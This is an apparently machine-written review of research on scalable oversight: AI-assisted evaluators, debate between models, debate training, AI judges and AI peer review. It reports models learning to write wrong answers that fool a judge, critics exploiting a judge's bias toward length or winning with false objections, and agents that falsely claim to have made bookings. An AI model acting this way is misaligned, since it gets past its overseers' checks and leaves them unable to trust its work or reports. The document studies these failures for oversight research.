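With AI help, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but they caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Sonnet alone got 34.7% of the questions wrong. Questions that Sonnet got wrong but people got right made up 12.7% of the total without help and about 7% with help. People without help also judged detailed unsafe plans more accurately, getting 89.7% right, compared with 81.2% for those who saw candidate answers and 84.9% for those who worked with Gemini.

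Showing alternatives was supposed to prevent this. But in a set of questions about spotting lies, only 11% of the people who picked a listed answer picked the right one when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another candidate was right. They couldn't have been following Sonnet's ranking, because they didn't know it. Perhaps the wrong answers came with more persuasive reasons. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but on questions about different cultures it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

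Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the results don't prove that the help caused the losses. The comparison was also somewhat unfair on two sets of factual questions, because the models giving advice couldn't search the web, while the models used as the "AI alone" baseline could. On one of those sets, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's candidate answers.

People and models did make different mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But nobody has a reliable way of knowing which to trust. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and assistance, and even with the best selection rule for each, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Similarly, *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis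 of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

Advice can also make several people wrong in the same way. In a very small trial, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI critique of a conference paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have improved the ratings, but they may also have anchored on its opinion, which would leave a developer with little more than a single judgment. A developer who measured reliability by agreement would conclude in either case that the ratings had improved.

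What an AI shows evaluators seems to affect how well they use its help. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they got search results and evidence without the model's verdict. They also suggest having people record their own judgment before seeing any advice, which at least preserves the corrections people would have made alone.

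### Setting two models against each other

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge only has to recognize a flaw once the opposing system has pointed it out. The proposal relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones when an opponent is looking for weaknesses.

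*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a debate helps people correct their judgments, using 507 people in five experiments. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

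Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, people could question a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People in the debate condition started below chance (50%), so roughly half of their gain came from undoing mistaken beliefs. They ended less than 8 points above chance, even though the debaters knew the subject much better. A weighted combination of several people's votes gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

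AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges who were right switched to a wrong answer more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong positions may be more persuasive in some settings.

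Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had AI models debate who committed the crime in detective stories with known solutions. Both sides had the same evidence and were not allowed to make anything up. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or anchor the reader on an early idea. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

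The size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points), and the data can't show whether any of the four techniques works alone. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so typical jargon probably has a smaller effect. But training would select for persuasive techniques in much the same way, over many more attempts.

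### Training against a critic

Most debate studies test models that were not trained to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on difficult math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of the human raters. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

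In the debate version, each round of training worked like this:

1. The model wrote a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, wrote a critique of it.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the solution was right.
4. The solution earned the share of votes in its favor, and the critique earned the rest. If six votes out of eight accepted the solution, it earned 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25.

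Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts and the model's solutions both stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

The method's stability matters more than its small gain of two points at the peak. A developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that soon declines.

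The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew long and won almost every time because the judge favored longer text. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They think training with debate will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a similar experiment by other researchers in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with false objections.

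The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques, so any gap in its knowledge affects both. If it lacked knowledge of double charges, it would probably write a solution that allows them and then fail to point them out in its critique.

### As the gap in ability widens

A more capable model can help the evaluator more, but also mislead her more. The five pairs of models in the study by Elasky and colleagues illustrate how it can help more. The gain below is in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

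| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
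| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but it still benefited from a critic. A wide gap in ability didn't hurt here, because the critic was free to agree with a correct answer and hadn't been trained to win.

A wide gap in ability between a stronger model and a weaker judge is more harmful when the model is trying to get past the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that an even weaker judge failed sooner during training, but adding a round for the model to answer the critique made up for this.

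Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on this using Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A player rated g points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>g/400</sup>)

which is 50% for equal players, 24% at a gap of 200 points and 9% at 400. In this framework, a model's rating at an oversight game depends on its general ability. The rating is flat for models too weak to play, rises with ability, and levels off once a model has mastered the game. The same gap in general ability can therefore matter a lot in one game and little in another.

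Engels estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points higher in general capability, allowing for intermediate models that each oversee a somewhat stronger one. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden traitors), 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fall as the overseen system gets stronger. Even debate would fail nearly half the time, which is far too often for a system that could do serious harm.

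### What limits an AI judge

An AI judge that replaces the human can read everything without tiring, but it has perceptual limits too, and it is weakest on problems it can't solve. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge solved about two thirds of the math problems when it tried them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge's verdicts then became less and less accurate unless a critic helped.

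AI judges also lean toward fluent writing. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) describe customer-service agents that explain their plan and politely confirm a booking but never make it. A judge that sees only the conversation may pass such a run. In their test, a small AI judge given ordinary instructions passed 17.3% of failed runs, and instructions refined on runs with known outcomes reduced this to 11.5%. The difference was only three runs, and the judge's overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. But Quinn and colleagues are right to look at false passes separately, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use, while a false rejection usually requires only another attempt.

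Shared errors among AI models are the hardest limit to remove. Shi and colleagues measured how often two sources were wrong on the same questions, on a scale from 0 (their errors are unrelated) to 1 (their errors always coincide). Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, scored 0.60, while people and a model scored 0.41. Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong on the same 25% or so of the test questions. Two judges that were each wrong 35% of the time, with unrelated errors, would both be wrong on only about 12%.

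Shared errors limit panels of AI judges just as they limit panels of people. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from its five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and it cost three times as much to run. Yang and colleagues warn of the same problem in training, where automatic feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

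### Why agreement with people can't show that a judge is better than people

Developers usually validate an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Suppose raters label 100 outputs as right or wrong and get 80 of them correct. A perfect AI judge would agree with the raters on only 80 outputs, while a judge that reproduced every label, including the mistakes, would agree on all 100. A developer who selected the judge with the highest agreement would therefore choose the less accurate one.

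An AI judge that agrees with these raters 80% of the time could be anywhere from 60% to 100% accurate. It is 100% accurate if the raters were wrong in all 20 disagreements, and 60% accurate if they were right in all 20. Measuring its accuracy therefore requires finding out who was right in each disagreement, using a known answer, a planted error or a later outcome.

This limits what *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (October 2026) can establish. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues interviewed senior experts about how they evaluate AI answers, turned that reasoning into written standards, had other experts label examples, and adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced those labels. The researchers work at or with Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from experts' standards, so they have an interest in the method succeeding.

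They tested the method on AI answers about the news. One judge sorted each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and marked whether a state controlled the outlet. Another decided whether each answer was politically neutral.

| Judgment | Agreement between two experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | AI judge's match with the experts' final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
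| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral answer | 0.72 | 0.86 |

An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers had set 0.67 as the minimum. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms, so the two columns aren't on the same scale. The experts agreed with each other much more than the three psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers did, probably in part because written standards had settled many questions in advance. For example, under those standards, an answer is neutral if the user asked for one side of an argument and the AI provided it. Another group of experts could reasonably have chosen a different rule.

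The researchers also asked two AI coding agents to each build a judge of sources without the experts' standards or labels. The judge with expert guidance had a kappa of 0.79 for identifying sources the experts considered bad, while the agents' judges had 0.30 and 0.03. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that capable models can't recover expert standards by themselves. That is true, but some of those standards were definitions that nobody had given the agents. A model without a panel's definition of a bad source may still identify accurate sources well.

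The paper acknowledges that "expert consensus is not the same as objective truth". Citing Kahneman and Klein, it suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis may meet their conditions for skilled judgment, although Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the experts who perform poorly. Like Goldberg's formulas, an automated judge would repeat any misconceptions that such experts share. The method is most convincing for questions whose answers someone can look up, such as who controls a news outlet.

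### AI reviews that editors preferred

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim that AI evaluators have surpassed human ones. The study used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

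Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each draft twice, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with specially written instructions and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the AI and human reviews without labels showing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

The AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs and together chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. King and Worthington also report that the AI ranked higher in every area of reviewing they examined.

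Differences in length and style do not seem to fully explain the AI's advantage. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the advantage remained when the researchers compared reviews of similar length or had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. GPT-5.5 first judged the reviews without the manuscripts. When the researchers also gave it the manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

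The criteria are more open to dispute. Erz (2026) objects in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that an AI model generated them and that nobody compared them with criteria written by people. Dolan describes them as the review service's own seven areas and says the AI judge decided which applied to each paper. Erz also notes that the expert judges may not have known the papers' fields.

A more serious problem with the editors' verdict is that they hadn't read the manuscripts. They could tell which review was clearer, more thorough and more constructive, but not whether a review had found the paper's worst flaw. The false claims are better evidence, because the reviews' claims could be checked against the manuscripts. Of 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews without web search, 57 (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews.

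That count still leaves out anything a review fails to mention. A human reviewer might notice that a study's treatment groups weren't comparable but get two small details wrong. An AI review consisting of ten accurate comments on the writing and figures would have a lower error rate, and an editor who hadn't read the paper might well prefer it. Planting known errors in the manuscripts, as the *BMJ* did, would show which reviewer finds more of them.

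King and Worthington say they didn't measure whether the reviews improved papers or publication decisions. They also disclosed that they had helped create and run rapidPeer. Other 2026 comparisons they cite had conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles, while two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria for 40 manuscripts. These studies used different models, so they don't establish how good current AI reviewers are.

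### Evidence that an evaluator can check

AI help extends what an evaluator can perceive when it gives her something she can check without trusting the AI, such as an input that makes a program fail or a passage that contradicts a claim. A debater can also do this by pointing to the weak step in an argument, if the evaluator can see why it is weak. Otherwise she is left with two opinions and may choose the one with more jargon.

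A verdict with a fluent explanation adds much less, and in the experiment by Shi and colleagues it seems to have led people to disregard some of what they already knew. An AI judge trained on raters' labels mostly applies the raters' existing standards more cheaply and consistently. It can add new information if it has knowledge the raters lack or can run tests they can't, but developers need some cases with known answers to find out whether it does.
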